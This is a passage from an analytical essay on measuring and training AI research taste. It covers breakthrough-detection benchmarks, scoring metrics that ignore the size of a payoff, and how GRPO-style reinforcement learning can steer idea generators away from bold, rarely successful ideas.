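- **Using recent ideas.** A test can include only work published after a model's stated knowledge cutoff. As *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out, a stated cutoff is not a list of the documents a model was trained on, so it can't prove that a test is clean.

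Unpublished experiments are the safest choice, but *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* includes only 33 pairs of them. If breakthroughs occur at a rate of 1 in 200, a set of that size would probably contain none. A test also needs recent ideas so that the model can't rely on memory, but it needs old ones for reliable labels, because breakthroughs can be recognized late.

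### The same scale or a different kind

These difficulties would matter much less if a judge could learn about breakthroughs from ordinary successes. Whether that is possible depends on what breakthroughs are.

Breakthroughs may lie at the top of the same scale as other good ideas. Suppose the logarithm of an idea's payoff is a weighted sum of its features plus noise. Every result, large or small, then helps to estimate the weights, and breakthroughs are the ideas with the highest weighted sums and good luck. A record of 10,000 varied results would provide roughly 10,000 useful examples instead of 50, so the error in the estimated weights would be about 14 times smaller.

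Alternatively, breakthroughs may differ in kind from ordinary successes. The features that make an ordinary idea successful, such as fitting easily into existing systems, could be irrelevant to a breakthrough or even count against it. The judge would then learn nothing useful about breakthroughs from ordinary results, however many it had.

**Evidence for a single scale** comes mainly from citations. Vital, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG*, predicted which papers in a materials science journal would be among its most cited. Their models separated the top tenth from the rest better than they separated the top half. A single scale predicts this, because the best papers are further from the average and noise is less likely to hide the difference. But Vital and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cutoff, so the result doesn't show that a model can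 learn about exceptional papers from ordinary ones, and their strictest cutoff was only the top 10%. GPT-5.5 identified the top 20% about as accurately as their models did, but they tested it only at that cutoff and acknowledge that it may have had prior information about the papers, which were from 2009 to 2020.

Li and Jacobson's model is better evidence. An earlier early-warning model, published by James Weis and Jacobson in 2021, used no text and relied on citation and network data from the years after publication, which nobody has when choosing an idea. The newer model needs only what is available on the day of publication. It also learns from the logarithm of citations, so the target for a paper with 1,000 citations is less than three times the target for one with 10, and ordinary papers dominate the training. Even so, it was much better than chance at finding the top 1% of papers.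 In a test on 62,555 papers from early 2024, the 5% it ranked highest received 36.7% of all citations over two years.

Tong and colleagues also found that a judge trained only on computer science papers improved at comparing papers in mathematics, physics and other fields. So at least some of what makes a paper successful is common to several fields. This makes a shared scale more plausible, though most of the comparisons were between ordinary papers.

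The evidence for a difference in kind comes from studies of surprise. Zhang and Evans found that papers with high perplexity, a measure of surprise, were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious journals in the natural and social sciences. Papers linked to *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 had an average perplexity of 12.25, and retracted articles averaged 12.09, compared with 9.15 for research articles in general.

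Surprise therefore predicts a wider range of outcomes more clearly than it predicts a better average. Bold ideas differ from safe ones in the same way. A judge that learns average success could give surprising ideas middling scores and miss what is valuable about them. Still, the celebrated groups were small, and a wide range of outcomes doesn't prove that different features cause exceptional success.

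Novelty is not a reliable sign of a breakthrough either. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examined 41 million papers and found that novelty was negatively correlated with disruption, a paper's tendency to replace earlier work in later citations. The share of novel papers rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020, while the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% to under 20%. A laboratory therefore can't solve the problem just by adding a bonus for novelty.

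In any case, citations may not teach a judge to recognise novelty. Li and Jacobson had a language model write 32 research ideas at a time and used their citation model to choose the best. Another language model rated the chosen ideas as more significant than ideas produced without selection, but no more novel.

The evidence for a single scale is stronger, at least for citations and down to about the top 1% of papers. It is weaker for breakthroughs like the Transformer, because highly cited papers include popular datasets and surveys, and because citations have a thinner tail than many other payoffs. The Transformer fits both views. Researchers had already found that attention improved LSTM translation systems, so ordinary results gave them some reason to expect more from it. But they could not tell from those results that removing the LSTM altogether would produce a gain that grew with scale.

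A mixture is therefore plausible, and a judge could still be useful. Suppose half of all breakthroughs are on the ordinary scale and the judge catches 80% of them, but it flags only 10% of the other half, the same rate at which it flags failures. Its overall recall is 45%, and about 1 flagged idea in 45 is a breakthrough, more than four times the original rate. But eight of every nine breakthroughs it finds are on the ordinary scale, so if the others are worth more on average, it misses more than 55% of the total value of breakthroughs.

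The laboratory can limit this loss by testing a small random sample of the ideas the judge rejects. It would have to run many of these tests to find a breakthrough, because only about 1 rejected idea in 330 is one in this example. But without them, the laboratory would record new results only for ideas the judge had flagged, and a new judge trained on that record would have little chance to learn what the old one missed.

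## What tests of research judgment measure

A laboratory choosing a judge model will usually look first at published test scores, most of which count how often a model picks the better of two ideas. A judge can score almost perfectly on such a test without being able to find breakthroughs, and a judge that can find them can score no better than chance.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas and can test 100 of them. Five are breakthroughs worth 500 each, and the payoffs of the other 995 range evenly from 0 to 2. One judge, the sorter, ranks the ordinary ideas perfectly but places breakthroughs at random. On average, its top 100 contains half a breakthrough, worth 250, and the best ordinary ideas add about 190, for a total of about 440. Another judge, the spotter, ranks ordinary ideas at random but places four of the five breakthroughs in its top 100. Its top 100 yields 2,000 from breakthroughs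 and about 96 from ordinary ideas, for a total of about 2,100.

The 1,000 ideas form 499,500 pairs, and only 1% of these include a breakthrough, so the sorter gets over 99% of pairs right and the spotter about 50%. Picking 100 ideas at random would bring in about 350, so the sorter gains only 90 over guessing despite its near-perfect accuracy.

Real judges are unlikely to be this lopsided, since skill at ranking ordinary ideas helps with breakthroughs if both lie on the same scale. But a score based on all pairs can't confirm that this skill helps with breakthroughs.

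A test score depends as much on the choice of pairs as on the judge. If the test kept only pairs whose payoffs differ by more than 2, every pair would contain a breakthrough, and the sorter would score 50% and the spotter about 85%.

### Which of two ideas performed better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* uses a label close to the one in this example. The better of two ideas is the one that wins on more benchmarks. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Like other pairwise labels, this one doesn't record how large a success was.

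The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training and 77% after training on 6,000 older pairs. The researchers also gave 45 pairs to 25 specialists in language processing, with five specialists judging each pair. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. Using the best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the specialists' score to 27.

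The trained model has therefore learned something about research outcomes that many specialists have not. The evidence from unpublished projects is more limited. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%), with a 95% interval from about 45% to 80%.

Both ideas in a published pair come from the same paper, because results from different papers often depend on different settings. Typically one is the paper's new method and the other is an existing one. A laboratory ranking its own proposals must instead compare new ideas with one another, including many that nobody would have published.

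The researchers also looked for superficial patterns in the judge's choices. It was about 82% accurate on pairs where the winner was more focused on new conceptual frameworks, and 61% accurate on the others. The judge therefore leans towards conceptually new ideas, so it at least isn't biased against bold ones. The labels can't be used to test whether it can tell a new framework with a huge gain from one with a small gain.

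*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also measures accuracy, but on choices between ways to proceed within a long task. On average, 14 models scored 58.1% on one group of engineering choices and 50.9% on the matching group of research choices. Each correct choice adds the same amount to the score, regardless of how much it was worth.

### Citations as the outcome

Tong and colleagues used only pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. This excludes pairs with similar counts, but the label still doesn't record how large the gap was.

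On 1,000 test pairs, Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter judge was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. On outcomes it had not trained on, it picked which of two papers had better conference review scores 88.5% of the time and which got more attention online 86.3% of the time. Fame explains only part of these results. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when the researchers compared papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely matched topics.

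Their test of the idea generator has a more serious problem. They define a generator's ability as its expected impact, which depends heavily on the largest successes, but they measure it with a win rate, which ignores the size of each win. Nobody carried out the ideas. Three language models decided by majority vote whether the trained or the untrained generator's idea had more potential impact, and the trained one won 81.5% of the time.

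Even if the three models had predicted every outcome correctly, a win rate could rank generators in the wrong order. In the running example, the safe idea beats the bold one in 199 of 200 comparisons but has a lower expected payoff.

*TastyBench* starts from a measure that does reflect the size of a success, the average number of citations a paper received per month in its first 15 months. It uses 38 papers on improved algorithms, selected from 200 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. A model compares descriptions of the papers' ideas two at a time, and an Elo calculation, the method behind chess ratings, turns its choices into a ranking. The score is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by citation rate.

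The ranking again discards the sizes, because being far ahead of second place counts no more than being slightly ahead. All 38 papers also had at least 20 citations, so the test contains no real failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly on it. This is weak evidence about what current models can do, because the test used so few papers and the models are now old. The results of Tong and colleagues suggest that training on citations would help.

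*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) retains more information about the size of a paper's payoff. It gives each paper a continuous score built from seven measures and evaluates a model partly by the relative error of its predictions. But relative error treats predicting 250 for a paper worth 500 as equal to predicting 1 for a paper worth 2, although the first prediction is off by 250 and the second by only 1.

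### Agreement with experts

Much AI safety research has no measurable outcome for years, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert preferences as labels instead of outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 safety proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

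When one researcher's initial scores favored one proposal over another, other researchers' scores agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among revised scores in which the researcher had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

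The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so most of these models can't be distinguished from chance or from each other.

Part of the failure comes from the way models read the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which the researchers were told to ignore. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

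Even with perfect labels, *TASTE* would not measure whether a model can detect breakthroughs. The top score of 5 means that a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, so a proposal that would transform the field can't score higher than a competent one. The final label also reduces the scores to a preference. A model that reached 77% would therefore be useful for filtering out weak proposals, but might be unable to pick out exceptional ones.

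Two other tests compare models' output with what researchers chose to do. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, measure how often a model prefers the future directions that a paper's authors described. They present the result as a profile of the model's preferences and don't treat the authors' choice as correct. *IdeaTaste* scores proposals by their similarity to papers that the same research community published a year later.

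Similarity to later papers is a poor way to identify breakthroughs. If a model had proposed the Transformer a few years early, the proposal would have scored badly because nothing similar appeared within a year. The unusual proposals in *IdeaTaste* do seem to have been weak, though. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models gave the worst reviews to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. But expert reviews can't show whether one of these proposals would have been a rare success.

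### Running every proposal

Most failures go unpublished, and expert opinions don't show how experiments turned out. Kanke (2026) dealt with both problems in *RTASTE* by having models propose small experiments and then attempting all of them. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. Each model worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five experiments each time. For each experiment, the model set a numerical threshold and estimated the chance of passing it. It then ranked the five. A separate model implemented the experiments, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each, and three models audited the results.

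This produced 415 experiments, including the ones their proposers had ranked last. One kind of label records whether an experiment passed its threshold. The other consists of the auditors' rating of its research value from 0 to 3 and their ranking of each set of five. All of the ratings come from models. A pass gives no credit for exceeding the threshold, and because the ratings stop at 3, they can't show how much more valuable a breakthrough is than other top-rated experiments.

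The pass label also depends on how ambitious a threshold the proposer set. Models proposed much the same experiment four times for one paper, and all four results supported the hypothesis. Three proposers had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter thresholds than the other models, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the two GPT models proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered both non-obvious and a step beyond the original paper. A judge trained on passes and failures would learn to prefer the more cautious models.

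The models' own rankings show the same preference. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the experiment they had written down first did about as well, and they tended to write down obvious follow-ups first. The first choice passed its threshold 47% of the time and the last choice 29%. When models ranked proposals without knowing who had written them, they put non-obvious steps beyond the paper first less often than random picking would have.

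Kanke points out that every experiment ran regardless of its rank, so models had no budget at stake and might rank more carefully if they did. These rankings contain information about which experiments are likely to work as planned, but little about which might matter most.

### Matching an expert with less compute

TasteVal, which Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, gives the strongest evidence of progress. It measures the outcome of a whole series of experiments in which the model learns from each result before designing the next.

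Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. They include curating training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code for every participant, using a single H100 graphics processor. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total. The participant sees scores on one set of data during the run, and the final score comes from another set.

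Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature before starting. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt, so a model must outperform a typical participant to match it.

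The main result is the compute multiplier. To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the weaker run's entire budget by the time the stronger run took to reach the weaker run's final score. They ran each of 20 models six times on each task and took the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, entirely above the expert baseline. An average run cost $282, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

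Results beyond the expert's best score don't raise the compute multiplier. A model that matches the expert after 20 hours gets a 2, whether it then finds something ten times as good or nothing more. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the answer into human units, but results beyond the score of Opus 5.0 still don't raise the multiplier.

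A separate performance multiplier does count such results. It scales the final score so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, with no upper limit. The best achievable scores on these tasks are far above what experts reached.

How much a breakthrough raises the overall performance multiplier depends on how scores are averaged. Each task's multiplier is the arithmetic mean of its runs, and the overall multiplier is the geometric mean across the eight tasks. If five runs on one task score 1 and the sixth scores 10, that task's multiplier is 2.5. If the model only matches the expert on the other seven tasks, with a multiplier of 1 on each, the overall multiplier is 1.12. With a score of 500 in place of the 10, it would be about 1.7, which is less than if the model scored 2 on every task.

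The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of the recent acceleration. Models have lately improved faster at reaching good results quickly than at reaching better results. Reaching good results sooner is valuable in itself to a laboratory short of processors, which can then run more than twice as many lines of research one after another in the same time.

TasteVal's scoring also suits bold ideas, because a participant submits one result from the whole run. A failed experiment uses processor time but doesn't lower the score.

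### Novelty, unclear goals and surprising results

Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether models used this freedom to try something new. They had a model classify 540 submissions by their relation to published work. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "Composed" ones combined known components, "Modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "Invented" ones contained a structural component absent from the literature. None of the 540 was Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

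The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. So the models' lack of inventions isn't evidence that people are better at inventing, and 40 processor hours may be too little compute for anyone to invent something. Modified submissions also became more common among the newest models. A breakthrough doesn't have to be Invented in this sense, either. The Transformer combined existing parts and might have counted as Composed or Modified.

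The tasks are easier than much research in one respect, because the participant always knows what to optimise. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and only described the goal. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this variant, and their results might have fallen as much.

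Those figures also contrast with Opus 5's near-chance performance on *TASTE*. A model can match experts at running a research project but fail to predict which proposals experts would prefer. Feedback from experiments probably explains some of the difference, since a poor first guess does little harm when the model can correct it after the next result.

In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next in that run. The best models have closed about half the gap between assuming that nothing will change and the lowest error that random variation allows. But Jaffe and Sherburn capped each error at 2 to limit the effect of outliers. Suppose 1 experiment in 200 improves the score by 50 times the typical change, and a model predicts none of these improvements. The misses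 would add 0.25 to its average error without the cap but only 0.01 with it, so predicting breakthroughs would barely lower its average error.

Models were also worse than experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A model used to find rare successes would need to repeat experiments, because a lucky run can look like a small breakthrough.

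Forecasts depend partly on how much of research TasteVal represents. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent growth rate into an existing model of AI progress, the estimated probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation and say progress may slow if further gains require new ideas and not only better tuning and adaptation. So far, though, the trend on their tasks has accelerated.

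### Scores that respond to the tail

A test of whether a judge finds breakthroughs has to use the size of each payoff, or at least score breakthroughs separately. The next table scores the two judges from the example in several ways.

| Score | Sorter | Spotter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 99.5% | 50.4% |
| Pairs in the right order, weighted by the difference in payoff | 56% | 81% |
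| Share of breakthroughs among the 100 ideas tested | 10% | 80% |
| Payoff collected, as a share of the maximum | 16% | 78% |

Weighting the pairs would be the smallest change to existing tests, because the papers behind the pairs report the size of each improvement and citation counts are public. The weights would need a common scale, since two points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten on another. Someone has to decide how much more.

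The total payoff from a fixed number of tests is the measure closest to what a laboratory wants to know. Li and Jacobson reported a measure of this type, the share of all citations that went to the papers their model ranked highest.

A judge could instead state the probability that each idea is a breakthrough, but the way those probabilities are scored matters. Kanke uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. This is reasonable for events that happen about a third of the time, but for rare events, skill barely changes the score. The judge from the previous section, whose flags cut the number of experiments per breakthrough from 200 to about 26, has a Brier score less than 3% better than it would get by giving every idea a probability of 1 in 200. The improvement is about 21% with the logarithmic score, which uses the negative logarithm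 of the probability given to what happened.

With few breakthroughs, none of these scores can rank good judges precisely, but they can separate a good judge from a useless one. A judge guessing at random would put four or more of the five breakthroughs in its top 100 less than once in 2,000 attempts.

The main obstacle is the work required to obtain outcomes. The unpublished projects in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* took expert researchers an average of 103 hours per idea. At that rate, 1,000 ideas would take about 50 years of full-time work. Kanke's automated experiments cost about $3 each when a single model proposed them, so 1,000 would cost about $3,000. But a 45-minute experiment can't detect a gain that appears only at a larger scale, and reviewers judged that only about 5% of the proposals opened a new direction.

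Adding famous past breakthroughs to the test would be even easier, but models may remember how those turned out. A laboratory can avoid this by recording how a judge ranks the laboratory's current ideas and scoring those rankings several years later, provided it also tests some of the ideas the judge ranked low. The judge will be obsolete by then, but the result would still show whether its training method produces judges that recognise breakthroughs. The laboratory could then apply that method to a newer model.

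## Why training on results can drift toward safe ideas

A laboratory with a good judge model still needs an idea generator that keeps proposing bold ideas. The usual training objective, expected reward, seems to guarantee this because it does not penalize risk, and the bold idea has an expected reward of 2.5, compared with 1 for the safe one. An algorithm that followed this objective exactly would keep raising the share of bold ideas until every proposal was bold.

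This is correct about the objective. But training has to use a small sample of results to estimate which kind of idea earns more reward, and that sample usually contains no breakthrough. Many algorithms also shrink large rewards before using them. Either problem can make a generator favor safe ideas.

### Wins the learner never sees

Learners that repeat whatever has worked tend to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards would not go near a cold one either.

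A group that stops trying bold ideas after poor early results won't find out if it has underestimated them. Suppose it tries 20 bold ideas and will stop if their average payoff is below 1. There is a 90% chance that all 20 fail, in which case the group stops with an estimate of 0 and never collects the results that would correct it. If one idea succeeds, the average is 25, ten times the true value of 2.5, but the group continues and later failures bring its estimate down toward the true value.

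This can happen even if the learner still chooses a disliked option, but less often. Denrell extends the theory to this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A group that cuts its bold ideas from 50 a year to 5 will wait an average of 40 years for its next breakthrough, up from 4, and will underrate bold ideas for most of that time.

The confidence margins used in bandit problems prevent this by making the learner retry neglected options, but GRPO has no such margin. Denrell and March found that the bias also weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. However, these protections also make the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

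Small samples can cause a similar bias even when trying an option costs nothing. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, and then chose one button for real money. Three of the six problems show the pattern:

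| Choice | Chose the first option after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 32 points with a 10% chance, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 32 points with a 2.5% chance, or 3 with a 25% chance | 64% | 12% |
| 4 points with an 80% chance, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The first option has the higher average payoff in every row. In the first two rows the rare event is the large prize, as it is for bold ideas. In the third row the rare event is getting nothing, and the students who sampled acted as if it were less likely than it was. Sampling made people more willing to take the risk in that row, so the effect isn't a general fear of risk.

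People avoided the risky option largely because they did not see its prize. In the first problem, the typical student drew from the risky option seven times, and 18 of 25 students never saw the prize of 32. Of the 19 who saw it less often than its probability implied, only one chose the risky option, while four of the other six did. Recent draws also had more influence, since the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half predicted 59%.

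Giving extra weight to recent results may be a human habit, but any learner that sees only seven results will often miss an outcome that has a 10% chance of occurring each time. *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, by Teodorescu and Erev, found that people's exploration rates were especially sensitive to the most frequent outcome of trying something new, which for bold ideas is failure.

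### Rewards that lose their size

The learners above receive the full payoff when a breakthrough occurs, but many training setups reduce the payoff before the learner receives it. A laboratory might cap rewards so that one faulty measurement can't dominate an update, or take logarithms to make their scale manageable. It might also record only whether an idea beat the baseline. In the running example, each of these changes reverses the ranking of the two ideas.

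| Reward used in training | Safe idea | Bold idea, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff itself | 1 | 2.5 |
| The payoff, capped at 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| The logarithm of the payoff plus one | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 1 for any positive payoff, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.005 |

Any cap below 200 makes the safe idea look better. The generator is accurately learning the wrong objective, so more data can't correct this, although it can correct the hot stove effect. A laboratory that rewards ideas for winning comparisons has the same problem.

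### One GRPO update, worked through

GRPO also flattens rewards, even when the laboratory gives it the original payoffs. Suppose a generator proposes a group of eight safe ideas and eight bold ones. If each bold idea has a 99.5% chance of failing, there is a 96% chance (0.995^8) that all eight fail. Each safe idea then earns 1 and each bold idea earns 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each safe idea's score, or advantage, is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each bold idea's is −1.

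If one bold idea succeeds, the mean rises to 31.75 and the standard deviation to about 120.9. The successful idea's advantage is (500 − 31.75)/120.9, or about 3.87, and a larger prize would barely change it. When one reward R is much larger than all the others in a group of G ideas, the mean is about R/G and the standard deviation is about R√(G − 1)/G. The largest advantage is therefore

(R − R/G) / (R√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

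The breakthrough's value cancels out, so the limit for a group of 16 is √15, or about 3.87, whether the breakthrough is worth 500 or 500 million.

The update makes the generator more likely to propose bold ideas if the advantages of the eight bold ideas sum to a positive number, and less likely if the sum is negative.

| Breakthroughs in the group | Probability | Total for the bold ideas | Total without dividing by the standard deviation |
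|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | −8 | −4 |
| 1 | 3.9% | +2.0 | +246 |
| 2 | 0.07% | +3.0 | +496 |
| Average over all groups | | −7.6 | +6 |

With the division, the total averages −7.6, so training shifts away from bold ideas even though they are worth two and a half times as much. At a success rate of 1 in 200, no payoff is large enough to reverse this. About one in six bold ideas would have to succeed for the average to favour them in such a group.

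Larger groups help because they contain more breakthroughs. By the same calculation, the average becomes positive at roughly 1,500 ideas per group, when a group typically contains three or four breakthroughs. Si and colleagues tested at most 256 ideas per round. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of groups has a similar limit, because a batch must also contain several breakthroughs for its spread to reflect the true spread of payoffs.

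The penalty for each failed bold idea grows as bold ideas become rarer. If a group contains fifteen safe ideas and one bold idea that fails, the bold idea's advantage is −3.87, which is equal in size to the largest positive advantage a lone breakthrough can receive.

The drift arises partly because safe and bold ideas share a group. If the laboratory used a separate prompt for each kind, each would have its own groups. In 92% of groups of 16 bold ideas, all would fail, so every reward would equal the mean and the update would be zero. In the other 8%, GRPO would reinforce the ideas that succeeded. The generator could then learn which bold ideas are better without drifting toward safe ones, but the laboratory would have to decide how many of each kind to request.

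In mathematics training, each problem normally has its own group of answers, so dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. One correct answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, for large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of a problem's success rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 14 at a success rate of 1 in 200 and 2 at a rate of one half. The same formula can therefore help a model learn difficult problems and make it less likely to propose bold ideas.

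### Training without the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. They objected that dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They also removed a division by the length of each answer, which had weakened the penalty on each word of a long wrong answer.

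Dividing by a small standard deviation can also make training unstable. If 16 safe ideas differ only through slight measurement noise, the division turns that noise into advantages of ordinary size. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this problem. The overview also shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are the same as RLOO's, up to a constant factor. RLOO is a method that compares each result with the average of the others in its group.

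In the running example, the total for the bold ideas averages +6 without the division, so the expected update correctly favours them.

But 96% of updates still make bold ideas less likely, and the generator may stop proposing them before the first breakthrough arrives. Suppose the updates are large enough that one losing group cuts the share of bold ideas from 50% to 40%. After ten losing groups, the share is about 8%. The generator has tried only about 36 bold ideas by then, and the chance that all of them fail is about 84%. The hot stove effect can therefore occur even in an algorithm whose updates are correct on average.

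Smaller steps reduce the risk, as Denrell and March's theory predicts. With steps a tenth as large, the share of bold ideas takes about 105 losing groups to fall to 8%. By then the generator has produced about 340 bold ideas, and the chance that all of them fail is about 18%. But smaller steps also require more experiments, since 105 groups contain about 1,700 ideas.

Large rewards also cause problems when they arrive. In a group with equal numbers of safe and bold ideas, one breakthrough pushes training toward bold ideas about 60 times as hard as a losing group pushes it away. With the larger steps, it would raise the share of bold ideas from 50% to practically 100%. That would help here, but a logging error that added 500 to a worthless idea's reward would have the same effect. A real language model might also learn to repeat the winning proposal almost word for word, because the update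 reinforces that particular text as well as boldness in general.

Engineers usually limit such jumps. GRPO divides an output's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. If the output has a positive advantage, GRPO stops rewarding further increases once this ratio passes a limit, often 1.2. This protects against faults but again reduces the extra weight given to very large rewards. If losing and winning groups both push the generator to the limit, each group has about the same effect, so losing groups have more influence in total because they are 24 times as common. Optimizers such as AdamW have a partly similar effect, because they divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

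Dividing every reward by the same fixed number avoids the flattening. If the laboratory divides all payoffs by 500, a breakthrough still counts 500 times as much as a safe idea, and the total for the bold ideas still averages above zero. But the ordinary updates become very small, so training is stable but slow.

Liu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about this trade-off. Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy on mathematics problems and stopped wrong answers from growing longer, but every reward in those experiments was 0 or 1, so none came close to a payoff of 500.

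### Whether training narrows what a model can reach

Mathematics and programming provide more evidence on the related question of whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model can find. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals Best-of-k when every payoff is 0 or 1.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while lowering its pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

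Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it.

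The gap grew during training. In one run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Trained models also tended to give answers to which the original model already assigned high probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mainly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

None of the simple remedies tested restored the original range. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly. Making the trained model's outputs more random also helped, but the trained model still fell short of the original. Six training algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division probably isn't the main cause of the narrowing in mathematics.

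Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did expand what the smaller model could solve. A laboratory could similarly train an idea generator on bold proposals that the generator would seldom write on its own, if such proposals exist.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a separate language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the base model it was trained from at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

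Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same reversal in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The objection that a model may reach the right answer by guessing matters even less for research ideas, because an optimizer that trains models twice as fast is valuable even if its inventor misunderstood why it works.

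Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the range often narrows but argue that training still adds something new. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell.

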